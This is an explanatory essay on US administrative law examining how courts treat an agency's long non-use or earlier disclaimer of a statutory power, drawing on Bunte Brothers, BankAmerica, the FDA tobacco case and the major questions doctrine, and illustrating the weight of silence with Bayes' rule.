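# Long Non-Use or Past Disclaimer of a Power as Evidence Against It

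## Agency power and the evidence of past practice

U.S. federal agencies work under statutes that are often decades old and worded in general terms. An agency sometimes claims that one of these statutes gives it a power it has never used, or one it used to say it lacked. If someone challenges the claim in court, the judges may count that history against the agency, reasoning that its earlier officials would probably have noticed the power if Congress had granted it. Courts have drawn this inference since at least 1941, and judges and scholars still disagree about how much it proves.

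A well-known example concerns tobacco. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medicines and medical devices under a 1938 statute, which defines "drug" to include articles, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any ...". In 1996 the FDA concluded that nicotine fits this definition and that cigarettes are devices for delivering it, and it issued rules to keep cigarettes away from minors. The wording gave the agency a reasonable argument, but the FDA had disavowed any such authority "since its inception", as the Supreme Court put it in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), which rejected the rules by five votes to four. The majority assumed for the sake of argument that a product could meet the definition without any medical claim by its maker, but still ruled against the agency because of how the rest of the statute worked and what Congress had done while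 the FDA was disclaiming the power.

### Delegated power and general words

An agency has only the power that a statute gives it, and it must be able to identify that statute. Adler (2024), in *The Delegation Doctrine*, traces this rule to Article I of the Constitution, which places all federal legislative power in Congress. Adler quotes *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), in which the Supreme Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers power on it. The rule applies however serious the problem is. The FDA had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. The Supreme Court accepted that this was among the most troubling problems in public health, but it still required a valid grant of authority from Congress.

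Levin (2024), in *The Major Questions Doctrine*, attacks most of the recent case law on agency power but grants that nobody disputes the need for a statutory source. He and Adler disagree about how much proof of a grant a court should require. Adler holds that courts should require more proof as the claimed power becomes more expansive, unusual or unprecedented. Levin objects that the separation of powers applies to every rule alike, so it cannot explain a stricter test for major rules. His objection is stronger against a constitutional argument than against a claim about how legislators behave, since they might well delegate large matters more explicitly than small ones whatever the Constitution requires.

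Congress often grants an agency power in a broad phrase instead of listing its powers one by one, which makes a particular grant harder to prove. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, polices "unfair methods of competition in commerce". By 1939 it was listing thirty-one kinds of practice under that phrase, from bribing a customer's employees to selling below cost, according to the majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Bunte Brothers, Inc.* (1941). The opinion also described unfair competition as a concept that Congress meant to be flexible. Agencies therefore routinely apply general words to a practice for the first time, and a court that treated every first use as suspect would defeat the purpose of writing the statute broadly.

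Other first uses of a power look more surprising. The Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set certain pollution limits according to the "best system of emission reduction". For decades EPA took this to mean equipment and methods that would make a plant run more cleanly. In 2015 it read the same words to include shifting electricity production from coal plants to cleaner sources, and the Supreme Court rejected that plan in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Judges in such a case have the text, the rest of the statute, and a record of how officials have applied them since Congress wrote them.

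### Non-use, disclaimer and novelty

An agency's "history" can mean three different facts, which support different conclusions, but courts tend to speak of it as one thing.

Non-use means that an agency has never exercised the power it claims under a statute. *Bunte Brothers* is a nearly pure example. The FTC had ordered an Illinois candy maker to stop selling packages within Illinois in which chance decided how much the buyer got. "Commerce" in the statute meant commerce between states, and the Commission argued that local sales fell within it if they hurt out-of-state competitors. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, rejected the argument and observed that the Commission had made no such claim for a quarter of a century.

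An agency's silence about a power is evidence of a statute's meaning only through what it suggests officials believed. If they did not act, perhaps they thought they lacked the power, and since they knew the statute well, perhaps they were right. Either inference can be wrong. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting in the Supreme Court, noted that an agency may have many practical reasons for not using a power. He also denied that the Commission had been silent, since it had argued for some control over local trade as early as 1921. Such silence gives Congress little to rely on, because no one has told legislators anything about the power.

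A disclaimer is an agency's own earlier statement that it lacks the power it now claims, so it leaves little guesswork about what the agency believed. Whether that belief was right depends partly on how close the officials who made the statement were to the drafting of the law. A disclaimer also informs Congress of the agency's position. Legislators may then write new laws on the assumption that the power does not exist, or see no need to forbid what the agency has said it cannot do. Lawyers use the term ratification for the inference that Congress adopted an agency's known view of a statute by legislating on the basis of it. The Supreme Court drew that inference in the tobacco case from statutes that Congress had passed since 1965. Even if the FDA had misread the 1938 statute for decades, Congress could have made the misreading binding by legislating on the basis of it.

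Some conduct falls between silence and disclaimer. In 1935 the FTC asked Congress for express authority over transactions "affecting" commerce, but Congress did not grant it. Frankfurter took the failed request as support for the narrow reading. Douglas answered that the request showed only that doubts existed. Douglas's reading seems the safer account of what the Commission believed, because officials who are fairly confident of a power may still ask for explicit language to avoid a lawsuit.

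The timing of a disclaimer also matters. In 2019, under a new administration, EPA repealed its 2015 plan and announced that the Clean Air Act did not permit it. Because this disclaimer came after the controversy had begun, it was poor evidence of how earlier officials had understood the law. When the Supreme Court weighed the provision's history, it looked to EPA's practice before 2015.

In the sense that now matters to courts, a claimed power is novel if it is both new and large. The Supreme Court calls a power that an agency newly claims to find in a long-standing statute an "unheralded power". Newness here means non-use. Size is a separate consideration, because it depends on the claim and not on the agency's record. It is evidence of how Congress was likely to write, not of what earlier officials believed or what Congress relied on. The majority in *West Virginia* reasoned that Congress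 rarely makes extraordinary grants of power through modest or vague words, so a reading that finds such a grant in them is probably mistaken.

A claimed power can be new without being large. When an agency first uses a modest power after fifty years, little besides the long non-use counts against it. An agency that claims control over a whole industry in the year after enactment has no history against it, though the scale of the claim would still make a judge hesitate. The Supreme Court cited "the history and the breadth" of EPA's claim together, so it is hard to tell how much either would have counted alone.

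### From deference to clear authorization

The tobacco case and several that followed it date from a period when courts deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Under *Chevron U.S.A., Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984), a court first asked whether Congress had directly settled the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable agency reading, even one it would not have chosen itself. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and told judges to interpret statutes for themselves.

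According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), courts may still give weight to the executive branch's view of a statute, especially if that view dates from about the time of enactment. An agency's early disclaimer of a power may therefore deserve more respect than a later reading that claims the power.

While *Chevron* was still in force, the Court also developed the major questions doctrine, the rule that an executive claim to power of vast economic or political significance needs clear authorization from Congress. In Levin's account, the importance of the question in *Brown & Williamson*, the tobacco case, was a reason to hesitate before reading an ambiguity as a delegation to the agency. In later cases it became a presumption against the agency. By 2022 the Court required more than "a merely plausible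 textual basis", and the majority presented this as what the earlier cases had always required. Levin thinks the majority overstated those cases. He argues that if the extraordinary character of *Brown & Williamson* had been enough to decide it, the justices would not have spent the first nine-tenths of their opinion on other arguments. He seems right about that case at least, since the majority there concluded that Congress had directly addressed the question.

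There is dispute over whether the doctrine is a clear-statement rule, meaning a rule that courts will not read a text to have a certain effect unless it says so clearly. Courts apply such a rule, for instance, before concluding that Congress has stripped a state of its immunity from lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *Clear Statement Rules, Textualism, and the Administrative State* (2023) explains that these rules are unusual because they can oblige a court to reject the reading it thinks best, whereas most presumptions that favor a particular outcome only help a court choose among plausible readings of an ambiguous text.

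Justice Neil Gorsuch places the major questions doctrine in this class and defends it as a protection for the separation of powers. Justice Amy Coney Barrett disagrees. Her concurrence in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the student loan case, treats the doctrine as part of ordinary reading, because people do not usually grant sweeping authority through general instructions and a sensible reader knows this. That is a factual claim about language, and the Congressional Research Service noted in 2023 that the only study to have tested it did not support her. The result weakens the appeal to common usage, but it does not settle how Congress drafts, since legislators may write more cautiously than ordinary speakers.

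If Barrett is right, a history of non-use is one more piece of context, which strong textual evidence can outweigh. If Gorsuch is right, it helps trigger a requirement of clear statutory language, and an agency that cannot meet that requirement loses even if its reading is the better one. The justices remain divided over the doctrine's role. Only three of them joined the part of the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that applied it to the president's tariffs, while three others reached the same result by ordinary interpretation.

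### Evidence against a grant and the lapse of a grant

None of these arguments depends on the idea that an unused power expires. American courts generally reject desuetude, the doctrine that a law lapses through long disuse. In 1872 and 1873 the local legislature of the District of Columbia passed acts making it a crime for restaurants to refuse service because of race. Nearly eighty years later prosecutors charged a restaurant company under those acts, and one view in the court of appeals was that disuse had made them unenforceable. The Supreme Court disagreed in *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953). Douglas, now writing for the Court, held that the executive's failure to enforce a law neither modifies nor repeals it, because repeal, like enactment, is a job for the legislature. He allowed that hardship to people who innocently break a forgotten criminal law might call for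 lenient enforcement, but held that it had no bearing on the law's validity.

In *Bunte Brothers*, Frankfurter had already reconciled this principle with the inference from silence. He wrote for the Supreme Court that authority Congress actually granted "cannot evaporate" through lack of use, but that an agency's failure to assert a power is significant in deciding whether Congress granted it.

Under desuetude, an agency had the power at the start and lost it by not using it. The inference from silence is that the agency never had the power, so an attempt to use it in the first year would have been just as unlawful. Clear text is therefore a good answer to the inference, but it would not prevent a true rule of lapse from applying. The acts of 1872 and 1873 plainly covered restaurants, so there was no ambiguity that eighty years of neglect could help resolve. An innocent explanation for the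 silence also weakens the inference. If the problem that calls for the power has only just appeared, earlier inaction shows very little about what Congress granted, but a rule of lapse would still take effect.

The distinction between treating non-use as evidence against a power and treating it as forfeiture is harder to maintain when history triggers a clear-statement rule. Suppose the best reading of a statute grants a large power, but not in clear words. An agency that used the power at once might face only ordinary interpretation and win, while one that waited forty years might face the stricter test and lose. The second agency would have lost a power that Congress granted because it delayed, which is close to the result that *Thompson* and *Bunte Brothers* rule out. Defenders of the doctrine can reply that courts require clear words because the power is large, and that delay merely confirms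 their suspicion. But then a court should reach the same result whether the agency waited forty years or one.

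## Why long silence can count against a power

When a court treats an agency's silence purely as evidence, the weight of that evidence depends on why the agency was silent. American courts usually approach the question through Frankfurter's opinion in *Bunte Brothers*, which Chief Justice John Roberts cited as recently as 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled against the president's tariffs. In a single paragraph on the Federal Trade Commission's silence, Frankfurter made two arguments, one about what the Commission needed and the other about what its officials believed.

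### Need and belief in *Bunte Brothers*

Candy makers called the packages in the case "break and take". Douglas noted in the Supreme Court that the FTC had ordered some 120 of Bunte Brothers' competitors to stop selling such assortments across state lines. Bunte Brothers could therefore keep using a sales device within Illinois that its out-of-state rivals had to give up. In *Bunte Bros. v. Federal Trade Commission*, the court of appeals considered it settled that the device was unfair and did not doubt the public interest in stopping it, so only the reach of the statute was in dispute.

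Frankfurter began with the words "unfair methods of competition in commerce". In his view, a sale inside Illinois was not competition in interstate commerce in either ordinary English or the usual language of legislation. He added that when Congress regulates local activity for the sake of interstate trade, it normally says so explicitly, as it had in the National Labor Relations Act. He would therefore go beyond the obvious meaning only if keeping to it would defeat the statute's purpose.

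The argument from need deals with that exception, because it would work even if every commissioner had privately believed the Commission had the power. The Supreme Court called the Commission's long silence "a powerful indication" that effective enforcement did not require control over local sales. But an agency can leave a harmful practice alone for years because it has more urgent work, and Douglas replied that delay hardly shows there was no need.

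The argument from belief is the one that later courts have repeated. Frankfurter started from an accepted principle, that an agency's established practice can help show how much power general words convey. He then held that a failure to assert a power is "equally significant" when it comes from officials "who presumably would be alert to exercise it". Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Officials who enforce a statute look for ways to make it effective.
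2. If they had thought that a useful power was theirs, they would probably have used it.
3. They did not use it, so they probably did not think they had it.
4. They knew the statute well, so they were probably right.

"Equally" seems too strong. An official who exercises a power commits the agency to a reading of the statute, and the people affected have a reason to contest that reading. Inaction doesn't commit anyone to a reading, and it may mean only that the question never came up.

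Frankfurter had a reason to think that the question had come up at the FTC. In the *Shreveport* case of 1914, the Supreme Court had let another agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, adjust railroad rates within a state when they discriminated against interstate traffic. The FTC's claim over local candy sales extended the same idea from railroads to business in general. Its lawyers could have based an argument for the power on *Shreveport* throughout the agency's existence. They made so little use of that argument that they probably doubted it would succeed.

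Douglas's remark about the practical reasons for delay is an objection to the second of the four steps. If officials often don't use powers they believe they have, their inaction is weak evidence that they think they lack a power.

### Gas leases and shared directors

Eight years later, the argument from belief helped defeat another agency in the Supreme Court, in *FPC v. Panhandle Eastern Pipe Line Co.* (1949). The Federal Power Commission regulated the interstate transport and sale of natural gas under a statute that exempted "the production or gathering of natural gas". Panhandle Eastern, a pipeline company, had transferred an estimated 12 percent of its gas reserves to a new company and planned to distribute the new company's shares to Panhandle's stockholders. The Commission asked the courts to halt the deal while it investigated whether Panhandle could still supply its customers. It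 argued that the exemption covered activities such as drilling wells but not a gas company's leases and reserves.

Justice Stanley Reed, writing for the Supreme Court majority, rejected that reading. The trial court had found that gas companies traded freely in leases and that the Commission had never claimed a right to regulate the transfers. The Commission did not dispute the finding. Reed also wrote that failing to use so important a power for over ten years indicated that the Commission "did not believe the power existed". He cited *Bunte Brothers* in support, although he had joined Douglas's dissent in that case.

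The longest of the three silences was in the Supreme Court's *BankAmerica Corp. v. United States* (1983). The Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law, forbids the same person to sit on the boards of two or more competing corporations "other than banks", subject to a minimum size and some further exceptions. In 1975 the government sued a group of banks, bank holding companies and life insurers, along with five people who each sat on the boards of both an insurer and a bank or bank holding company. The government argued that the exception covered only a pair of banks, so a bank and an insurer could not share a director. The companies answered that it covered any pair that included a bank.

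Justice Byron White, in dissent, tested the wording with an imaginary law barring anyone from owning two or more automobiles "other than Fords". He thought one could read that law as either permitting or forbidding a person to own a Ford and a Chevrolet. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the Supreme Court's majority, thought the statute's words plainly favored the companies. He added that for over sixty years the government had neither sued over a director shared by a bank and an insurer nor asked such a director to resign. Quoting both earlier cases, he concluded that this inaction "strongly suggests" the government had not read the statute as granting the power.

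White called the sixty years of inaction the most appealing argument on the majority's side. He agreed that it suggested what officials had believed, but he denied that their belief should decide the meaning of the statute. He pointed out that agencies change their interpretations and that courts had upheld such changes after many years of a contrary view. Of the four steps, White accepted the third and rejected the fourth, while Douglas had objected to an earlier one.

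### When silence is informative

None of the three majorities set out a test for when silence counts, but their reasoning depends partly on the agency's officials having known the statute well enough to notice the power if it was there. That is easier to assume of an agency that administers one main statute every day than of an official whose department enforces hundreds of laws and has had no reason to study a neglected section.

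Long silence counts against a power only if there were also occasions to use it. An agency with authority over a certain kind of sale will have no reason to use it if nobody makes that kind of sale. The length of the silence is a poor guide, because fifty years without an occasion are weaker evidence than five years in which the agency faced the problem every month and did nothing.

For silence to count against a power, officials must have had both the means and a motive to use it. They might have believed they had the power but not used it because doing so would have taken a large staff or a long lawsuit. Their inaction is harder to explain if they only had to send a letter.

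Finally, there should be no other explanation for their restraint. Officials may hold back because they expect a political fight, because another authority already has the problem under control, or because they fear that losing in court would take away powers they already use. They could have any of these reasons even if the power was validly granted.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why these facts matter so much. Let G stand for the claim that Congress granted the power, and N for the fact that the agency never used it. P(G) is the probability of a grant before anyone considers the agency's history, and P(N | G) is the probability that the power would have gone unused if Congress had granted it. The rule then gives the probability of a grant once the history is known:

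P(G | N) = P(N | G) × P(G) / [P(N | G) × P(G) + P(N | not G) × P(not G)]

Suppose the statute's text and structure make a grant of the power as likely as not, so that P(G) is 50 percent. Suppose also that an agency without the power would certainly never have used it, so that P(N | not G) is 1. If officials were alert and had many chances to act, the probability that a granted power would go unused might be only 0.1. The probability of a grant then falls to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9 percent. If no occasion to use the power ever arose, that 0.1 might become 0.9, and the probability of a grant falls only to 0.45 / 0.95, or about 47 percent. The record of non-use is the same in both examples, and the results differ only because a granted power would be much less likely to go unused in the first.

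These figures are illustrative. Courts do not calculate probabilities this way, and nobody has measured how often agencies leave valid powers unused. The formula still helps separate two questions that judges tend to treat as one: how plausible the agency's reading was initially, and how much the agency's history should change that assessment.

The effect of long silence can be measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the silence is if the power exists, divided by how probable it is if the power does not exist. In the two examples, the ratio is 0.1 and 0.9. A ratio near 0 counts heavily against the power, while a ratio near 1 leaves the initial view almost unchanged.

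The assumption that an agency never uses a power it lacks favors the challenger. Agencies sometimes overreach, and on the majority's view all three of these agencies eventually did. If an agency without the power had a 20 percent chance of trying to use it, silence would be slightly weaker evidence against the power, and the 9 percent in the first example would rise to about 11 percent. A mistaken estimate of how often real powers go unused would distort the result far more.

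That estimate has to allow for officials who fail to recognize a real power and for officials who recognize it but hold back. If officials recognize a real power 80 percent of the time, and use the powers they recognize 90 percent of the time, they will use 72 percent of real powers and leave 28 percent unused. If the chance that the power was granted started at 50 percent, non-use would then lower it to about 22 percent. Douglas's practical reasons for delay apply to officials who recognized the power but held back, and White's warning against treating an agency's past view as decisive allows for officials who misread the statute.

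All three opinions mention how long the silence lasted, and the same arithmetic shows why the length matters. Suppose an agency that has a power has a fixed chance of using it each year. The table starts from an even chance that the power was granted and gives the chance that remains after silences about as long as those in the three cases.

| Years of silence | If a real power had a 2% chance of use each year | If a real power had a 9% chance of use each year |
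|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 28% |
| 25 | 38% | 9% |
| 60 | 23% | under 1% |

On these assumptions, ten years of silence about a power that officials would often want is nearly as informative as sixty years about one they would seldom want. The table also overstates the effect of long silences, because it counts every year as a fresh decision. New officials tend to inherit their predecessors' view of what the agency can do. If the first generation decided that a power did not exist and nobody looked at the question again, sixty years of silence may reflect only one judgment.

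The even starting point does not fit the three cases, because in each the majority thought that the text favored the challenger before it considered the agency's record. If the text alone had put the probability of a grant at 20 percent, the more telling kind of silence, with its ratio of 0.1, would reduce that to about 2 percent, but the agency was already likely to lose. These decisions therefore do not show that silence can defeat a reading that is otherwise the better one. If the text had instead put the probability at 95 percent, the same silence would still leave it at about 66 percent. This is one possible explanation for why disuse did not defeat the FTC in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950).

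### How the three silences compare

In *BankAmerica*, the government's silence is hard to explain if it had the power. The Justice Department and the FTC both enforced the Clayton Act, and shared directors were public record. The trial court found that about 40 percent of insurance company directors in America also sat on the board of a bank. That figure described the 1970s, but the Supreme Court said the practice had been widespread for all sixty years.

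The statute covers only corporations that compete with each other, so even on the government's reading, not every shared director would have broken the law. The majority thought many of the banks and insurers probably did compete, since both make loans. The companies in the lawsuit lent on a large scale. At the start of 1975, the three banks had $6.5 billion in outstanding real estate loans and the four insurers had $32 billion, according to the court of appeals in *United States v. Crocker National Corp*, an earlier stage of the same litigation. The government therefore had many occasions to act, at least by then. It also had an easy way to act, since it could have asked directors to resign before suing anyone.

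White's dissent contains a possible explanation for part of the silence, although he raised it to interpret the debates of 1914. When Congress passed the Clayton Act, the prevailing doctrine was that insurance companies did not engage in interstate commerce, and it was uncertain whether banks did. The statute applied only to corporations engaged in commerce, so officials might have thought for decades that they could not reach these companies, whatever the words "other than banks" meant. The Supreme Court removed the obstacle for insurers in 1944, and White cited a 1963 decision for banks. Counted from those dates, the unexplained silence before the 1975 lawsuits lasted thirty-one years for insurers and twelve for banks, rather than sixty. Even twelve years is meaningful when so many shared directors were in plain view, but it is much less than the majority claimed.

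Burger gave some weight to the thousands of people who had served on both kinds of board believing it was lawful. The government offered not to sue directors who resigned within a reasonable time, but it could not protect them from private lawsuits. The directors' situation is a good reason to hesitate before changing a settled reading. But it adds little evidence of what Congress meant in 1914, because the directors were relying on the same official inaction that the majority had already counted.

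The silence in *Bunte Brothers* is more ambiguous. The FTC worked with its main statute every day, and it had the *Shreveport* ruling to argue from. Occasions to use the power must have been common, because the Commission policed dozens of practices and local sellers compete with out-of-state ones in almost every trade. But Bunte Brothers gained its particular advantage in candy only because the Commission had ordered rivals to give up break-and-take packages in interstate trade, so there was no such imbalance to correct before those orders.

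Douglas denied that the FTC had been silent, citing its 1921 argument in a case against the Canfield Oil Company, where it relied on *Shreveport*. Frankfurter answered in a footnote that the Commission's counsel had apparently argued for the power but that the Commission itself had not found that the company discriminated against interstate commerce. This may be enough to show that the Commission never exercised the power. It is a weaker answer on whether the Commission believed it had the power, since lawyers who argue for a power in court presumably think it might exist.

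Fear of losing in court could explain much of what followed. Officials who thought the power arguable might well have spent their time on interstate cases they were likely to win and asked Congress to clarify the rest, which is roughly what the FTC did. If so, the twenty-five years suggest that officials doubted they had the power more than that they were convinced they lacked it. Frankfurter's reading of the text and his reluctance to give a federal agency "pervasive control over myriads of local businesses" without a clearer mandate probably did more to decide the case than the Commission's record.

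*Panhandle Eastern* is the weakest of the three on silence alone. Ten years is not long, and the dissent disputed whether the Commission had ever had a real occasion to use the power. Justice Hugo Black complained that the finding about free trade in leases rested only on affidavits filed for a preliminary motion. He also relayed the Commission's explanation that earlier trades had served to consolidate gas reserves and improve service, and that none had undercut its authority, as it believed this deal did. If that is correct, a Commission with full power over the transfers would have had no reason to stop any of them, so its inaction was about as likely whether or not it had the power. Reed's opinion for the Supreme Court did not answer this point and relied on the Commission's failure to dispute the finding.

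The Commission also had a strong motive to act once this deal appeared. Black wrote that the reserves had cost Panhandle $160,000 and that the new company valued them at $10 million. Under the Commission's method, customers' rates would have reflected the lower figure as long as Panhandle kept the reserves. An agency that acts quickly against the first harmful transaction it meets probably has not long believed that it lacked the power to do so.

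In a footnote, Reed cited better evidence of what the Commission believed about its power. Before Congress passed the Natural Gas Act, the Commission's own solicitor explained in a brief for a House committee that a very similar bill made no attempt to regulate "the production or gathering facilities" of a gas company. This contradicted the distinction between activities and facilities that the Commission later relied on. The brief dates from the drafting period, so its value as evidence does not depend on how many lease sales took place afterward.

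*BankAmerica* involved a similar but later document, a 1950 report in which the FTC interpreted the Clayton Act's ban as not covering directors shared between banks and other companies. Burger, writing for the Supreme Court, cited the report as a further sign of the government's position, while White insisted that neither enforcement agency had ever expressly adopted that reading. If Burger was right about the report, the government had not been entirely silent, because one of the two agencies had stated its view in writing twenty-five years before the lawsuits.

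## Disclaimers and the tobacco case

Agencies do not usually deny having a power they think they have, so a disclaimer like the one Burger saw in the FTC's 1950 report is fairly credible. The FDA had denied for decades that it could regulate ordinary cigarettes. The majority in *Brown & Williamson* used those denials mostly as evidence of what Congress had in mind when it passed later tobacco laws, and less than one might expect as an expert's admission about the 1938 statute.

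### The 1996 rule

The FDA proposed its tobacco rule in August 1995 and received over 700,000 comments, more than on any other subject in its history, according to the Supreme Court. The final rule, issued a year later, prohibited sales to anyone under 18 and required shops to check photo identification for buyers under 27. It banned free samples, packs of fewer than twenty cigarettes, and vending machines outside adult-only premises. It also limited most printed advertisements to black-and-white text and kept outdoor advertising at least 1,000 feet from schools and public playgrounds. The agency concentrated on minors because it had found that 82 percent of adult smokers had their first cigarette before age 18.

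The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 defines a "device" much as it defines a drug. The term covers an instrument, machine or similar article "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", but not one that works mainly through chemical action. The FDA called nicotine and the cigarette that delivers it a "combination product", which it believed it could regulate under either its drug powers or its device powers. It chose the device powers because they were more flexible. They allow it to restrict a device's sale if nothing else would give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

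The word "intended" in both definitions was difficult to satisfy because cigarette makers no longer advertised their products as sedatives or slimming aids. The FDA found intent anyway because nicotine's effects were so well known that the makers must have foreseen them, most consumers used tobacco to get those effects, and the companies' own research showed that they designed cigarettes to deliver active doses of nicotine.

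Tobacco manufacturers, retailers and advertisers sued in North Carolina. The trial judge held that the FDA could regulate tobacco but had gone too far in restricting advertising. The court of appeals then ruled that the agency had no authority over tobacco, and the Supreme Court agreed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justices Antonin Scalia, Anthony Kennedy and Clarence Thomas. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Justices John Paul Stevens, David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

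### A law that would have required a ban

O'Connor's first argument hardly depended on the disclaimers. She reasoned that if cigarettes were devices, the Act would require the FDA to take them off the market. The Act forbids the sale of a "misbranded" device, including any that is dangerous to health when people use it as its label suggests. The FDA must also sort devices into three classes by risk. Cigarettes would fall into the highest class, and the agency cannot approve a device in that class without reasonable assurance that it is safe. The FDA's own findings about the harm of smoking ruled out any such assurance.

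Congress, however, plainly wanted tobacco to remain on sale. It had called tobacco marketing one of the country's "greatest basic industries" in a statute, and its cigarette laws since 1965 regulated warnings and advertisements on the assumption that sales would continue. O'Connor, writing for the Supreme Court, concluded that tobacco did not fit within the Act, because the Act would require the FDA to ban it and Congress did not want it banned.

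The FDA had tried to avoid this result by taking a broader view of safety. It conceded that tobacco is unsafe in the ordinary sense but argued that it also had to consider the effects of a ban. Millions of addicted people might suffer withdrawal, and a black market might sell them even more dangerous cigarettes. O'Connor replied that, under the Act, the product itself must be safe for the person using it. She noted that, on the FDA's reading, continued smoking by adults would count as a benefit to health, although the rule was meant to reduce smoking.

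Breyer answered that the argument leads just as easily to the opposite conclusion, that the FDA has authority over cigarettes and must ban them. He thought a duty to ban would limit the agency's choice of remedies but not its jurisdiction. He also denied that the duty existed, since the Act provides that the agency "may" start proceedings to ban a dangerous device. In his invented example, unregulated smoking kills four people in a thousand, regulated smoking kills one, and a ban kills two because of the black market, so regulation is the safest choice. LSU's *Reading a case closely*, an annotated teaching copy of the opinion, objects that the FDA has phased out dangerous drugs but has never kept one on the market for fear of a black-market substitute.

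Breyer is right that a required ban doesn't logically rule out FDA jurisdiction. But neither the FDA nor Congress wanted a ban, which makes a reading of the Act that leads to one more doubtful. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), which concerned greenhouse gases, the Court distinguished the tobacco case partly because regulating emissions would not lead to such a ban.

### What the FDA said and what Congress did

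O'Connor's second argument was that Congress had ratified the FDA's denials that it had authority over tobacco. Her opinion for the Supreme Court compiled a long record of these denials, though officials did not always give the same reason for them.

| Year | Speaker | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Bureau of Chemistry, the FDA's predecessor | The 1906 drug law did not reach tobacco without therapeutic claims |
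| 1963 | FDA Bureau of Enforcement, in a letter to FDA directors | Tobacco without therapeutic claims met none of the 1938 Act's definitions |
| 1964 | Surgeon General Terry, to a House committee | Existing FDA laws gave no authority over cigarette labels or advertising |
| 1965 | FDA Deputy Commissioner Rankin, to a House committee | The FDA had no jurisdiction over tobacco "unless it bears drug claims" |
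| 1972 | FDA Commissioner Edwards, to Congress | The Act did not reach cigarettes sold for smoking pleasure, and Congress had kept the subject for itself |
| 1977 | FDA Commissioner Kennedy, rejecting a petition | Cigarettes were not a drug unless sellers made health claims |
| 1980 | FDA Commissioner Goyan, rejecting another petition | The FDA had no jurisdiction over ordinary cigarettes as devices |
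| 1983 | Assistant Health Secretary Brandt, to both houses | Congress had reserved tobacco regulation to itself |
| 1988 | FDA Commissioner Young, to a House subcommittee | Regulating tobacco under the Act did not look possible |

During the same period Congress built a separate system of tobacco regulation. In January 1964 the Surgeon General published a report on the deadly effects of smoking, and a week later the FTC proposed strong warnings on cigarette packages and in advertisements. Congress responded with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required a milder warning, that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and barred regulators from requiring any other health statement on packages. A 1969 statute strengthened the warning, banned cigarette advertising on radio and television, and made the bar on other package statements permanent.

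Congress went on to require regular reports on tobacco's addictiveness in 1983, change the cigarette warnings in 1984, and extend much the same system to smokeless tobacco in 1986. In 1992 it made certain federal grants to the states depend on their prohibiting tobacco sales to minors.

O'Connor counted these six statutes and added an episode involving the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The commission had thought it lacked the power to regulate cigarettes as hazardous substances, but in 1975 a trial court held that it could. Congress removed tobacco from the commission's authority the following year, before the commission could act.

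### Admission or background

A disclaimer has value as an expert's admission about the original statute even if nobody in Congress knew about it, but it matters as background to later laws only if legislators knew.

The FDA's 1963 letter was addressed to the agency's own directors, so it is decent evidence of how the FDA then read the Act. It is poor evidence of what legislators believed when they voted in 1965 unless they had seen it, and O'Connor cited it from the record of a 1972 hearing. The 1964 and 1965 testimony is much better evidence of what legislators believed, because officials gave it to the House committee considering cigarette legislation.

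O'Connor relied on the FDA's disclaimers as background. She wrote that the decision did not rest on the agency's change of position, because agencies may revise their readings of a statute. The consistency of the earlier position mattered as context for the tobacco laws, but even for that purpose it was "not crucial". This part of her argument therefore rested on Congress's ratification of that position, and she made a separate argument about a ban.

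O'Connor was probably wise not to rely on the disclaimers as an admission, because they are weaker evidence of one than the length of the record suggests. The Bureau of Chemistry's 1914 announcement concerned the 1906 law, whose definition of a drug covered medicines listed in two official reference works and substances for treating or preventing disease. Congress added the words about "the structure or any function of the body" in 1938, so the Bureau could not have been interpreting them. O'Connor still described the FDA's claim as contrary to its representations "since 1914".

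The earliest denial she quoted under the 1938 Act is the 1963 letter, written twenty-five years after Congress passed the law. Around the time of the drafting, officials had described the new definition as very broad. Breyer pointed out in the Supreme Court that the FDA wrote the language itself and told a Senate subcommittee in 1933 that it was "admittedly an inclusive, a wide definition". The agency's chief called it "all-inclusive" the next year. These officials were not claiming power over tobacco, and the FDA admitted that nothing showed Congress had considered tobacco in 1938. As expert testimony about the words, though, their statements are older than the denials and come from people closer to the drafting.

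Edwards in 1972 and Brandt in 1983 based their denials on what Congress had done since 1965, not on the 1938 text. If the FDA inferred from the tobacco laws that it had no role, and the Court then used the FDA's statements to interpret those laws, part of the evidence is circular. Denials made before the first tobacco law in 1965 don't have this problem.

### Why ratification is contested

Congress can know an agency's view and do nothing about it for many reasons, so O'Connor emphasized that Congress had acted. It had passed laws on tobacco and health after the FDA repeatedly said it had no jurisdiction, and she thought Congress had passed them on the assumption that the FDA was right.

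O'Connor's best evidence was the prohibition on requiring additional health statements. Warnings and directions on labels are central to how the FDA regulates drugs and devices. If Congress had believed that the FDA already had authority over cigarettes, it would have had little reason to take away one of the agency's main tools without mentioning the others. O'Connor conceded that the prohibition alone did not exclude the FDA, but she considered the overall inference "unmistakable".

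Breyer thought the later laws were equally consistent with a wish to leave the FDA's authority unchanged, whatever its extent. None of them expressly denied the agency jurisdiction over tobacco. The labeling prohibition was a response to the FTC, and nobody claimed the 1996 rule violated it. In an earlier case, the Court had limited the same prohibition to its literal terms.

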